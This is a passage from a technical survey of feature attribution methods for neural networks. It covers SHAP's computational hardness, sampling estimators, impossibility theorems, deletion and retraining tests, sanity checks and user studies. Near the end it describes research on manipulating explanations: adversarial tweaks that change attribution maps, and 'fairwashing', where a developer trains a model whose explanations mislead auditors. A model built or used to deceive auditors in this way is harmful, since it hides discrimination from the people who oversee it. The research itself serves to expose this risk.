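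### Can an algorithm avoid going through every coalition?

SHAP scores can be computed exactly and quickly for some models. A linear model's scores follow directly from its weights, and there are fast exact algorithms for decision trees. For neural networks, theoretical results suggest that a fast exact algorithm is unlikely.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that if the features are independent, computing SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. By completeness, subtracting the sum of the scores from f(x) gives the average. More surprisingly, the scores can also be recovered from only a few averages.

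The product x₁x₂ shows how this works. Let each feature be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the input be (1, 1). The empty coalition has a value of ¼, the two coalitions of one feature have values of ½ each, and the full coalition has a value of 1. The totals by size are therefore ¼, 1 and 1. Now pick a number z and raise each feature's probability of being 1 from p to (p + z)/(1 + z). The proof shows that

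(1 + z)² · (new average output) = ¼ + 1·z + 1·z²

With z = 1, for example, the probability becomes ¾ and the average output 9/16. Multiplying by 4 gives 2¼, which equals ¼ + 1 + 1. If we didn't know these three totals, we could find them by computing the average output at three values of z and solving the three resulting equations. With n features, this method needs n + 1 averages instead of 2ⁿ coalition values. We can then calculate a feature's SHAP score from the totals with that feature fixed at 1 and the totals with it fixed at 0.

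The average output can be very hard to compute. If a network outputs 1 for every solution of a logic puzzle and 0 otherwise, the number of solutions can be calculated from its average output. Nobody knows a fast general way to count them, and most researchers believe that none exists. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that the average is hard to compute even for logistic regression, which is a single neuron with an S-shaped output function, and therefore also for networks built from such neurons.

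Marzouk and colleagues prove that the baseline version of SHAP is still hard to compute for neural networks, even though it involves no average over the data. For example, a network might output 1 if x₁ is 1 and the other features solve a puzzle, and 0 otherwise. If the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones, each coalition of the other features is one attempt at the puzzle. Adding x₁ to the coalition raises the output by 1 if the attempt succeeds and leaves it unchanged if it fails. The score of x₁ is therefore positive if the puzzle has a solution and zero otherwise, so a fast way to compute the score would also be a fast way to tell whether such puzzles have solutions.

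For simpler models, computation time depends heavily on the value function. For a decision tree with the training data as the reference distribution, an algorithm can compute interventional scores in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Computing conditional scores for the same tree and data is hard. Van den Broeck and colleagues point out that a well-known tree algorithm had been described as computing conditional scores exactly, and that no correction can make it both exact and fast unless a whole class of counting problems can be solved quickly.

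Marzouk and colleagues also studied SHAP scores averaged over all inputs, which people use to summarise a model. Averaged baseline and interventional scores can still be computed in polynomial time for linear models, decision trees and tree ensembles that predict a number. For neural networks with S-shaped activation functions, averaged baseline scores are also computationally hard.

#### Width matters more than depth

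*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) identifies width as the property that makes SHAP scores hard to compute for binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all either −1 or +1. The computation stays hard even if the number of layers is fixed, but takes polynomial time if the number of neurons per layer is fixed.

A rough explanation is that a wide network can check a solution to a puzzle in a few layers, with one neuron for each condition and a last neuron to check that they all hold. In a narrow network, an algorithm can go through the features one at a time and store only a running count for each neuron. With 100 features and three neurons, there are at most 101³ combinations of counts, about a million, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions of features. If each neuron also switches on at a low count, the algorithm can stop counting there, and the number of combinations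 no longer grows with the number of features.

This clarifies where the difficulty comes from, but it doesn't help with today's language models, because their layers are thousands of neurons wide and their activations take many more than two values.

#### Does hardness rule out good estimates?

If a model's output lies between 0 and 1, one feature's SHAP score can be estimated with a standard error of at most 0.01 by drawing 10,000 random orders of the features and averaging what that feature adds to the output in each. This takes 20,000 model calls, however many features there are.

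However, the scores get smaller as the input gets longer. If 1,000 tokens share an output of at most 1 and none of them lowers it, the average score is at most 0.001, a tenth of the guaranteed error of 0.01. Reducing the guaranteed error to 0.0001 would take 10,000 times as many calls. Real errors are usually much smaller than the guaranteed error, because most tokens add almost nothing to the output in most of the orders in which they can be added, but the estimates for weak tokens can still be mostly noise.

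Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, show that this problem has no fast solution in the worst case. They consider yes/no formulas such as "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₂ and x₃)". Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee SHAP scores with a small *relative* error for all such formulas, even if each bracket contains at most two features. If the brackets can be longer, no fast algorithm can always tell which of two features has the higher score. Many users care only about the ranking, but settling for a ranking or approximate scores doesn't always make the problem easier. However, these results concern specially built formulas and give little indication of how often the same difficulty arises with trained networks.

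### Exact scores for small networks

The theorems are about worst cases, so an algorithm can still do well on many actual networks. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses methods developed to prove that a network behaves safely for a range of inputs. These methods give guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the network's output without trying every input in the range. The algorithm applies them to groups of coalitions, and splits a group in two if the bounds are too far apart.

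In the earlier function f = 2x₁ + x₂x₃, at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, x₂ adds between 0 and 1 to every coalition of the other two features, so its score lies between 0 and 1. The algorithm then splits the coalitions into those with x₃, where x₂ always adds 1, and those without x₃, where it always adds 0. Each group has half the total weight, so the score is exactly ½. The algorithm doesn't need to split on x₁, because x₁ doesn't affect how much x₂ adds.

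The saving grows with the size of the problem, as long as the network is close to linear within each group. For a fully linear model, the first bounds give the exact score. The table shows median times for some of the datasets, with 100 reference inputs. "Within 10%" means the algorithm has determined each score with an error of at most 10% of the network's output.

| Dataset | Features | Neurons in hidden layers | Trying every coalition | Verified SHAP, within 10% | Verified SHAP, exact |
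|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 32, 32 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German | 20 | 8 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | failed | 17 s | 25 s |
| Auto | 25 | 32, 32 | failed | 81 s | 316 s |
| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | failed | 269 s | failed |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | failed | 13 s | failed |

A failure means the program ran out of memory or exceeded the ten-minute limit. On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, the new algorithm didn't reach tight bounds either, so the number of features alone doesn't predict whether it will succeed.

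With 60 features, bounds of plus or minus 10% are too wide to rank most of them, because the average feature's share of the output is under 2%. In a separate run on one Sonar input with a 400-second limit, the bounds narrowed to about 1.1%, which is enough to pick out the strongest features.

Boetius and colleagues also explained a handwritten digit, divided into 64 squares, using a black baseline. The algorithm found the exact scores in 34 seconds despite the 2⁶⁴ coalitions, which they attribute to the output being constant across many of them. The black baseline probably helped a lot, because much of such an image is already black and replacing those squares with black changes nothing.

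The time for the exact calculation seems to depend less on the size of the network than on the complexity of the function it has learned. On the mushroom data, Boetius and colleagues trained networks with up to 32,768 neurons in one hidden layer, and the time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. All but the smallest of these networks solved the same easy task almost perfectly, so they had probably learned similar functions. Changing the type of neuron had a bigger effect. The exact calculation took 25 seconds with eight ReLUs and 670 seconds with eight tanh neurons.

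The digit network has fewer than 200,000 parameters, so the language model discussed above is at least 40,000 times larger. For now, exact scores are mainly useful for checking estimation methods on small networks.

### Better estimates from fewer calls

Sampling each coalition together with its opposite improves the estimate with little extra computation. Orders of arrival can also be sampled in pairs, each with its reverse. For f = 2x₁ + x₂x₃, adding the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives the changes (2, 0, 1), and the reverse order gives (2, 1, 0). Their average is (2, ½, ½), the exact Shapley value, after two of the six orders. An order and its reverse give the exact value for any function in which features interact only in pairs, because each member of a pair comes last in exactly one of the two orders.

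Other methods change which coalitions the sample contains. LeverageSHAP, from 2025, favours coalitions that most influence the fitted line. Boetius and colleagues measured errors against the exact scores and found that LeverageSHAP's were smaller than KernelSHAP's, which confirms earlier results on smaller problems.

Methods can use even fewer model calls if only a few groups of features interact. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, so estimating every pair would take far more calls than KernelSHAP uses. But if only a few dozen pairs matter, a method that finds them can predict the values of coalitions it hasn't sampled. TreeMSR works somewhat like this. It fits decision trees to the sampled values, computes the trees' Shapley values exactly, and corrects for the trees' errors. It did very well in earlier tests, many of them on tree-based models, but Boetius and colleagues found that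 its accuracy on neural networks varied widely across datasets.

*Adaptive* methods choose each coalition based on earlier results. *ShapleIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model that predicts the value of every coalition and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then evaluates the coalition that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. With at most 512 evaluations on problems with 8 to 101 players, it was at least as accurate as KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP and the tree-based method in almost all cases, and often much more accurate.

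Choosing a coalition also takes computing time, which grows with the fourth power of the number of players. For 1,000 tokens, it takes about 10¹² operations, fewer than one pass through the 8-billion-parameter model. A bigger drawback for language models is that the method has to choose coalitions one after another, whereas KernelSHAP can run its coalitions in parallel. The method makes most sense when a single evaluation takes a lot of computation, for instance because it requires retraining a model, as was the case in most of the tests.

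#### Fewer players

Treating whole sentences or image regions as single players also reduces computation. Twelve groups have 4,096 coalitions, so exact scores for twelve parts of a prompt take about as much computation as KernelSHAP's default estimate for 1,000 separate tokens. Ten groups need a quarter of that.

Grouping features affects the scores as well as the level of detail. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), each feature gets ⅓, so x₂ and x₃ together get ⅔. If x₂ and x₃ form one player, that player and x₁ each get ½. The scores for a document can therefore depend on how a user splits it, for example into one long part and many short ones.

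#### Training a network to predict the scores

When very many inputs need explanations, a second network can learn to predict the scores. FastSHAP introduced this approach, training the second network, called the explainer, to minimise the same error as KernelSHAP's fitted line, but averaged over many inputs. The explainer then needs a single pass to score a new input, and adding the same constant to each score makes the scores complete.

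*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to models that take both text and images, to measure how far a model's answer follows from the question alone. The method, Seq2SHAP, groups the image patches into larger regions and needs two runs of the model plus one pass through the explainer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with KernelSHAP at 1,500 coalitions as the reference.

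| Method | Model calls | Seconds per input | Correlation, first benchmark | Correlation, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,500 | 23.37 | 1 | 1 |
| KernelSHAP | 850 | 13.42 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| KernelSHAP | 200 | 3.30 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Seq2SHAP | 2 | 0.13 | 0.989 | 0.991 |

Seq2SHAP is about 180 times faster than the standard and loses little accuracy on this measure. But the correlations are for a single summary number per question, which combines the average score of the text tokens with that of the image regions. Errors in individual scores partly cancel in such averages, so the table doesn't show how accurate each token's score is. KernelSHAP with only 200 coalitions did slightly better than Seq2SHAP, which suggests that the summary is fairly easy to estimate.

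The 0.13 seconds do not include training. Preparing a training set of 10,000 questions with 200 coalitions each would take 2 million model calls, enough for KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions to explain about 1,300 questions. A trained explainer therefore saves compute in a system that needs explanations all the time, but not in a study of a few hundred cases. A new version of the model generally requires a new explainer.

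### What one study spent

In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) used KernelSHAP to find which adjectives in a prompt change how well language models answer exam questions. The players were 100 adjectives, and a coalition's value was 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. The main experiment used 200 coalitions for each of 285 questions and five models, or 285,000 model calls. Two follow-up studies, on the wording of the prompt and on interactions between adjectives, brought the total to about 1,425,000.

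Even so, 200 coalitions are few when the fitted line has 100 scores to estimate, one for each player. The software's default of 2,248 coalitions would have required 3.2 million calls for the main experiment alone. Malmqvist reports that the ten strongest adjectives for each model passed a significance test, but that the estimates in the middle of the ranking are noisier.

This noise makes one of the findings hard to interpret. Malmqvist repeated the experiment on a second exam for two of the models, and the new ranking of the adjectives barely correlated with the old one (0.002 and 0.019). Malmqvist concludes that an adjective's effect depends on the task. That may well be true, but two very noisy rankings would also be uncorrelated if the true effects were the same on both exams. Repeating the estimate on the same exam with new coalitions would help distinguish the two explanations.

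The follow-up studies involved only five adjectives at a time, which form 32 coalitions, yet Malmqvist sampled 100 for each question. Trying all 32 once would have given the exact Shapley values for those answers and cut the number of calls from 1,140,000 to at most 364,800.

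## Whether the scores predict what the model would do

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores from IG, SHAP or any other complete and linear method can't safely be treated as predictions of what the model would do. An applicant whose income has a positive score in a loan decision can't safely conclude that a higher income would raise the output, and an auditor can't safely conclude from a zero score that the model ignores a feature. People often draw such conclusions anyway. The paper gives the example of a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

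### One score, many behaviours

With a single feature, completeness makes the score equal to f(x) − f(x′), whatever the slope at x. The table shows four functions, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(2x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3x up to x = ½, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 − 5x up to x = ½, then x | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

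The top three functions all have a score of 1, but a small increase in x raises the output of the function x, leaves the output of min(2x, 1) unchanged and lowers the output of the function below it. The function in the bottom row behaves exactly like the function x near the input, but its score is −2.

The theorem extends this to many features. Suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the user's lowest success rate over all models where the output rises and the lowest over all models where it falls add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin already achieves this total, with a success rate of ½ in each case, so no way of reading the scores comes with a better guarantee than guessing.

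Linearity extends the argument from one feature to many. In this theorem, it means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Any function in the table is also a model of many features that ignores all but one, and that feature's score stays the same. Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model with any combination of behaviour near the input and score.

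The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user asks about, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size are. The theorem doesn't apply if the user asks about moving the feature all the way to the baseline. In that case, if there is only one feature, the score gives the exact effect of the change.

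Bilodeau and colleagues also show that errors can be common in a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. They report that at x = 1 the score and the slope have different signs at least a quarter of the time. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs then differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time.

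The condition they give for this result is too weak, since it only requires the baseline's average of xⁿ to lie between ½ and 1. A single baseline of 0.8 meets it, but the score is then 0.36a − 0.2 and the sign is wrong only 2% of the time. The one-quarter figure holds if the baseline values also average zero, as they do for centred data.

### Trained networks and two objections

To test whether the same problem arises in trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starts and explained 20 examples per network. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They used these to check whether the scores predicted if raising the feature would give a higher output than lowering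 it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On some tabular tasks, the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better. On the images, every method was near chance. IG generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum than when it was the average, but a user could not have known this beforehand.

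The theorem describes the worst model in a class, but training may favour simpler functions. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this objection, and their experiments partly answer it. The image experiments are a harsh test, though, because changing a single pixel by a tenth of its range hardly affects a classifier's output. The tabular results are more worrying, because there the gradient captured information that SHAP and IG did not.

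One could also object that the scores explain something other than what the model would do. Sarpong and Commey hold that attributions are meaningful only relative to their assumptions, such as the choice of reference. On this view, a score of 1 for the falling function in the table is correct, because it explains why the output is 1 and not 0. I think this is right, so the theorem is evidence of a misuse of IG and SHAP more than a mistake in them. But the misuse is common, and it resembles the earlier cases where a feature that couldn't affect the prediction had the highest Shapley value.

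Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To test whether a model responds to a feature, a user can change that feature at random within the range of interest and see whether the output moves. If the output changes gradually, any change to the feature that shifts it noticeably is surrounded by similar changes that also shift it, so enough random trials will find one. They consider a model whose output changes no faster than its features, and a user who wants to detect a 1% shift in output from changes of up to 5%. When ten pixels change together, about 20,000 queries find such a shift at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For one feature, their formula gives five queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so the method works best for questions about a few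 features.

### Deleting and inserting features

Most researchers test scores by experiment. *Deletion tests*, such as those used on the LRP variants, replace the highest-scoring features first, and *insertion tests* start from an empty input and restore the features in the same order. These tests show whether a ranking identifies features whose removal affects the output, but they don't measure how the output responds to small changes.

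Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted such tests because a damaged input may confuse the model whichever features are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on pictures damaged the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the pictures, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen pictures like these.

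The replacement value also affects the result. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked attribution methods using nine replacements and 6,000 explanations of a vision transformer. The deletion rankings depended too much on the replacement to be reliable, as they had with a ResNet-50. The insertion rankings were more stable, though less stable on the transformer than on the ResNet. A test can also favour a method that resembles it. Leave-one-out scores always pick the best first feature to delete if they use the same replacement as the test.

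*ICE* (2026) found the same dependence in language models, where a researcher can delete a token or replace it with another. It recommends reporting results for at least two kinds of removal, comparing them with random scores, and treating any disagreement as real uncertainty about the explanation. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes such a random control when comparing methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

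Deletion tests are still useful for comparing closely related methods under identical conditions. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested a method that traces credit back through the tokens a model has already written to the prompt, whereas the usual approach links each written token directly to the prompt. With Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, 500 examples and five underlying attribution methods, the tracing method did better in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average and 30% at most. On mathematics problems with four models, the average gain was 16%. This is good evidence that intermediate tokens matter when assigning credit, but a relative gain doesn't show how accurately the scores predict any particular change.

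Madsen and colleagues call scores faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated error, and only if the model's training prepared it for those changes. The second condition addresses the problem of damaged inputs. Their Steerling-8B meets this condition when a test hides tokens with its mask, because it learned to fill in masked text. For most other models, nobody can be sure that a deletion test meets it.

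### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with unfamiliar inputs. It has four steps:

1. Score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. A lower accuracy means that the scores found more of the useful pixels.

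They first tried it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when the useless features were removed first, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

They then tested 18 versions of attribution methods on three large image datasets, training five networks for each condition. The plain gradient, IG and *Guided Backprop*, a backward pass that drops negative values at each ReLU, all did worse than removing random pixels. Squaring the gradients of noisy copies before averaging them, or taking the variance of those gradients, did far better than random removal, but ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, did not.

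*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When DeepSHAP, IG or Guided Backprop was used to choose which pixels to remove, the retrained networks lost no accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone.

These results are weaker evidence against the scores than they seem, because ROAR tests a new network instead of the one the scores explain. The earlier model, for example, uses x₁ and ignores its copy, x₂, so a perfect attribution gives all the credit to x₁. After the test removes x₁, the new network learns to use x₂ and loses no accuracy, so the perfect attribution scores badly. Hooker and colleagues recognise this redundancy problem and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy is removed. In photographs, where neighbouring pixels carry much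 the same information, the drop may come very late.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal what the image showed. If a method removes exactly the pixels that show a bird, a new network can learn to recognise the bird-shaped hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that such leaks strongly affect the results. Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), reduces the leaks and cuts computation by up to 99% by skipping the retraining.

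Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another bias that affects both tests. They blurred the attribution maps before using them to choose pixels. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it can't add information about it. Yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons in ROAR and 78 of 81 in ROAD. Taking the maximum over small neighbourhoods, which also makes a map coarser, helped nearly as often.

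The reason is that removing a connected region destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels. Song and colleagues showed this on bird photographs with two kinds of random removal, neither of which uses the network.

| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy after removing random pixels | Accuracy after removing one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
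| 90% | 62% | 5% |

A random rectangle scores far better on ROAR than random pixels do, which puts IG's grainy maps at a disadvantage against smoother ones. This bias alone can't explain why IG also scored worse than random pixels, which are just as scattered. Information leaking through the shape of the removed area might explain it.

### Randomising the network

A method that explains a network should give different maps for different networks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. In a separate test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled training labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

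The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed a great deal in both tests. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from gradients in the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop's maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers had random weights.

The result for IG and gradient-times-input depends on how one compares the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after several groups of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so a bright shape on a black background shows up whatever the network has learned. A viewer could easily mistake this shape for evidence about the network.

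Critics have since questioned what a failure means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. Even an untrained network may respond mostly to it, so similar maps for the trained and untrained networks could both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks without this problem. In one, each image combined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. The maps for the trained network highlighted that photograph, while the maps for an untrained network highlighted both. Guided Backprop passed this test, as did the gradient.

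Binder and colleagues, who had shown that pure noise does very well on randomisation tests, add that randomising a layer may not change the network much. In a ResNet, *skip connections* carry signals around each group of layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes often stayed clearly correlated with the originals. If the scores change little, a faithful map should change little too, so anyone who runs the test should also report how much the outputs changed.

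Randomising a network's weights can expose an attribution method that ignores the network. Passing this test is much weaker evidence about a method's quality, since a method can respond to every weight and still assign credit badly.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can also plant a feature and check whether a method finds it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) changes the labels of a real dataset so that the original features predict them weakly or not at all. It then adds a feature that predicts them well, such as a watermark at the top of images in one class and at the bottom of images in the other. A network that still classifies accurately must be using the watermark. Without the label changes, the network could classify accurately from the original features alone.

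*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compares pairs of networks trained so that the same part of an image matters more to one than to the other. Some common attribution methods were more likely than others to assign importance to parts that mattered little.

Such tests work only if the planted answer describes the network and not just the data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) argues that many benchmarks for tabular data define the right answer without reference to the model. This matters when several features carry the same information, because the trained model can come to rely on any of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), whose experiments use boosted decision trees, reports that retraining with a new random seed changed the feature with the highest SHAP score in 68% of 77 public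 datasets. If the retrained model does rely on a different feature, a faithful score must change too, so no single answer derived from the data can be right for both models.

*Suppressor* features cause a similar dispute. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise, x₂ is the same noise alone, and a model recovers the signal by computing x₁ − x₂. With a signal of 1 and noise of 2, the inputs are 3 and 2, and IG with a baseline of zeros gives scores of 3 and −2. x₂ alone contains no information about the signal, but the model can't recover the signal without it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tests methods on images where background pixels act as suppressors, and counts only the pixels of a planted shape as important. By that standard the score of −2 is an error, although it describes the model correctly.

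*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by building its networks by hand, so the right answer follows from the weights. But a method may work on a small handmade network and fail on a large trained one.

#### Known edits in a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*, tested scores for 116 learned features from a middle layer of GPT-2 small. They trained a small network to tell positive from negative film reviews using these features, and attributed its output to them. Then they increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlation between the measured effects and each method's scores, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

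| Method | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP (computed with DeepSHAP) | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| IG | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the two correlations of 0.28 were statistically significant. The scores therefore weakly indicated which features had large effects, but not whether those effects were positive or negative. The three methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at between 0.42 and 0.80, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

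An important weakness of the test is that the scores explain the small added network, while the measured effects are changes in GPT-2's own output. A learned feature can carry information about sentiment that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose its next word. In that case, even perfect scores for the added network would fail the test.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also used 100 pairs of sentences to test edits with a known effect. When they added a clause expressing a feeling to a neutral sentence, the scores identified the learned features that had changed with a success rate of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, the rate was only 0.52, probably because the learned features for a missing word are inactive and so receive little credit.

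### Changing the explanation without changing the output

A slightly altered input can produce a completely different explanation. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, took a photograph of a dog and searched for a tiny change that would make its attribution map look like the map for a cat. The search minimises

‖h(x_adv) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²

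where x is the original image, x_adv the altered one, h the attribution map, hᵗ the map they want and g the network's outputs. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the outputs where they were. They could even produce a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

They repeated this with 100 images for each of six methods, including IG, gradient-times-input and LRP with the z⁺ rule. All the altered images looked nearly identical to the originals and kept their classification, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. Three other network designs gave similar results.

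The function max(x₁, x₂), whose IG scores jump between the inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), shows how this can happen. The output is 1 at both inputs, but the gradient turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The inputs that give an output of 1 form a line with a sharp corner, and the gradient is perpendicular to that line, so a short step around the corner turns it by 90 degrees. ReLU networks have a huge number of such corners. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that how far the gradient can turn depends on how sharply the surfaces of constant output bend and on the distance moved along them.

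To smooth out the network's sharp corners, they replace each ReLU with (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βx)) while computing the explanation. A smaller β gives a gentler curve and a tighter limit on how far the map can change. With β around 1, the maps for manipulated images again resembled the original maps. This takes one forward and one backward pass, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad, which gives similar protection. However, the map now explains a smoothed copy of the network. If the real network has a sharp corner at that input, the unstable map accurately described its slopes.

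Someone who controls the model has even more freedom. Real data usually fill only a thin part of the space of possible inputs, and a network's slopes in directions that lead out of that part don't affect its outputs for real data. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a developer can choose these slopes freely, and so can train a model to give misleading explanations without changing its decisions. Similarly, adding 10x₁(1 − x₂) in the earlier example changed the SHAP scores but no output for real data. An auditor who receives only the explanations could therefore approve a model that discriminates.

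### Do the scores help people?

Even accurate scores are of little use if people can't draw correct conclusions from them. Researchers test whether people can by using *simulation*, in which participants try to predict a model's output with and without explanations. The input can be new or an altered version of one that the explanation covered.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected over 2,100 responses from people doing both kinds of task. LIME's scores helped them predict the output of a model of tabular data, but the results were poorer with text. As *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) summarises, none of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped when participants saw them only while learning about the model. The same paper describes a study in which attribution maps didn't help people predict how a model would answer questions about pictures, and a more favourable study in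 which people had to guess the output from the explanation alone.

Explanations can also raise trust without improving judgement. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) reviews studies in which people tended to believe an algorithm that came with a wrong or even random explanation. Data scientists also relied too heavily on tools such as SHAP.

Because studies with people are slow, some recent work uses a language model as the participant. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) turned attributions into sentences and gave them to a language model that had to predict another model's answers to altered questions. Pointing out the highest-scoring words barely improved its predictions and sometimes made them worse. Pointing out whole sentences helped more, probably because single words lack context. Rewriting the explanation in more fluent prose added very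 little.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can ignore the explanation and work out the answer itself, so a correct prediction may not depend on the scores. It also cites two comparisons in which a model's written reasoning helped predict its answers much more than attributions did.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* gave participants a harder task than prediction. They edited hotel reviews to make the language model BERT less confident in its classification, while keeping the meaning clear to a human reader. This required knowing which words BERT would respond to. According to Galinkin's account, neither LIME nor IG helped them lower BERT's confidence, but a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT's predictions did. The linear model's weights showed how each word affected its output across all the reviews.

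## From single decisions to the whole model

Critics have made three separate arguments against relying on explanations of single decisions.

An attribution score holds for only one input. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, point out that a pixel's importance belongs to one picture, so averaging pixel scores over many pictures doesn't show what matters for a class in general. Tabular data can have the same problem. The earlier classifier outputs x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0. Whenever x₁ is 1, x₃ has a leave-one-out score of zero, so a user could explain a thousand such cases without learning that x₃ decides the output when x₁ is 0. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, note that reading through thousands or millions of attribution maps is laborious, and that the result depends on the reader's alertness and expertise.

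Another argument is that a map shows which parts of an input influenced the model's output, but not what the model computed from them. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. For three people of very different ages, the maps all highlight the eyes. A closer analysis suggested that the network had responded to large irises in the child, the visible white of the eye in the young adult and wrinkles in the oldest person.

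The third argument, from Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, is that attribution needs an input to explain, so it can't reveal how a model behaves on inputs nobody has tried. If a network labels every picture containing a certain sticker as a bullfrog, no attribution map will show this until someone explains a picture with that sticker, and by then the user can already see that the label is wrong. Attribution graphs have the same limit, since each one describes a single prompt.

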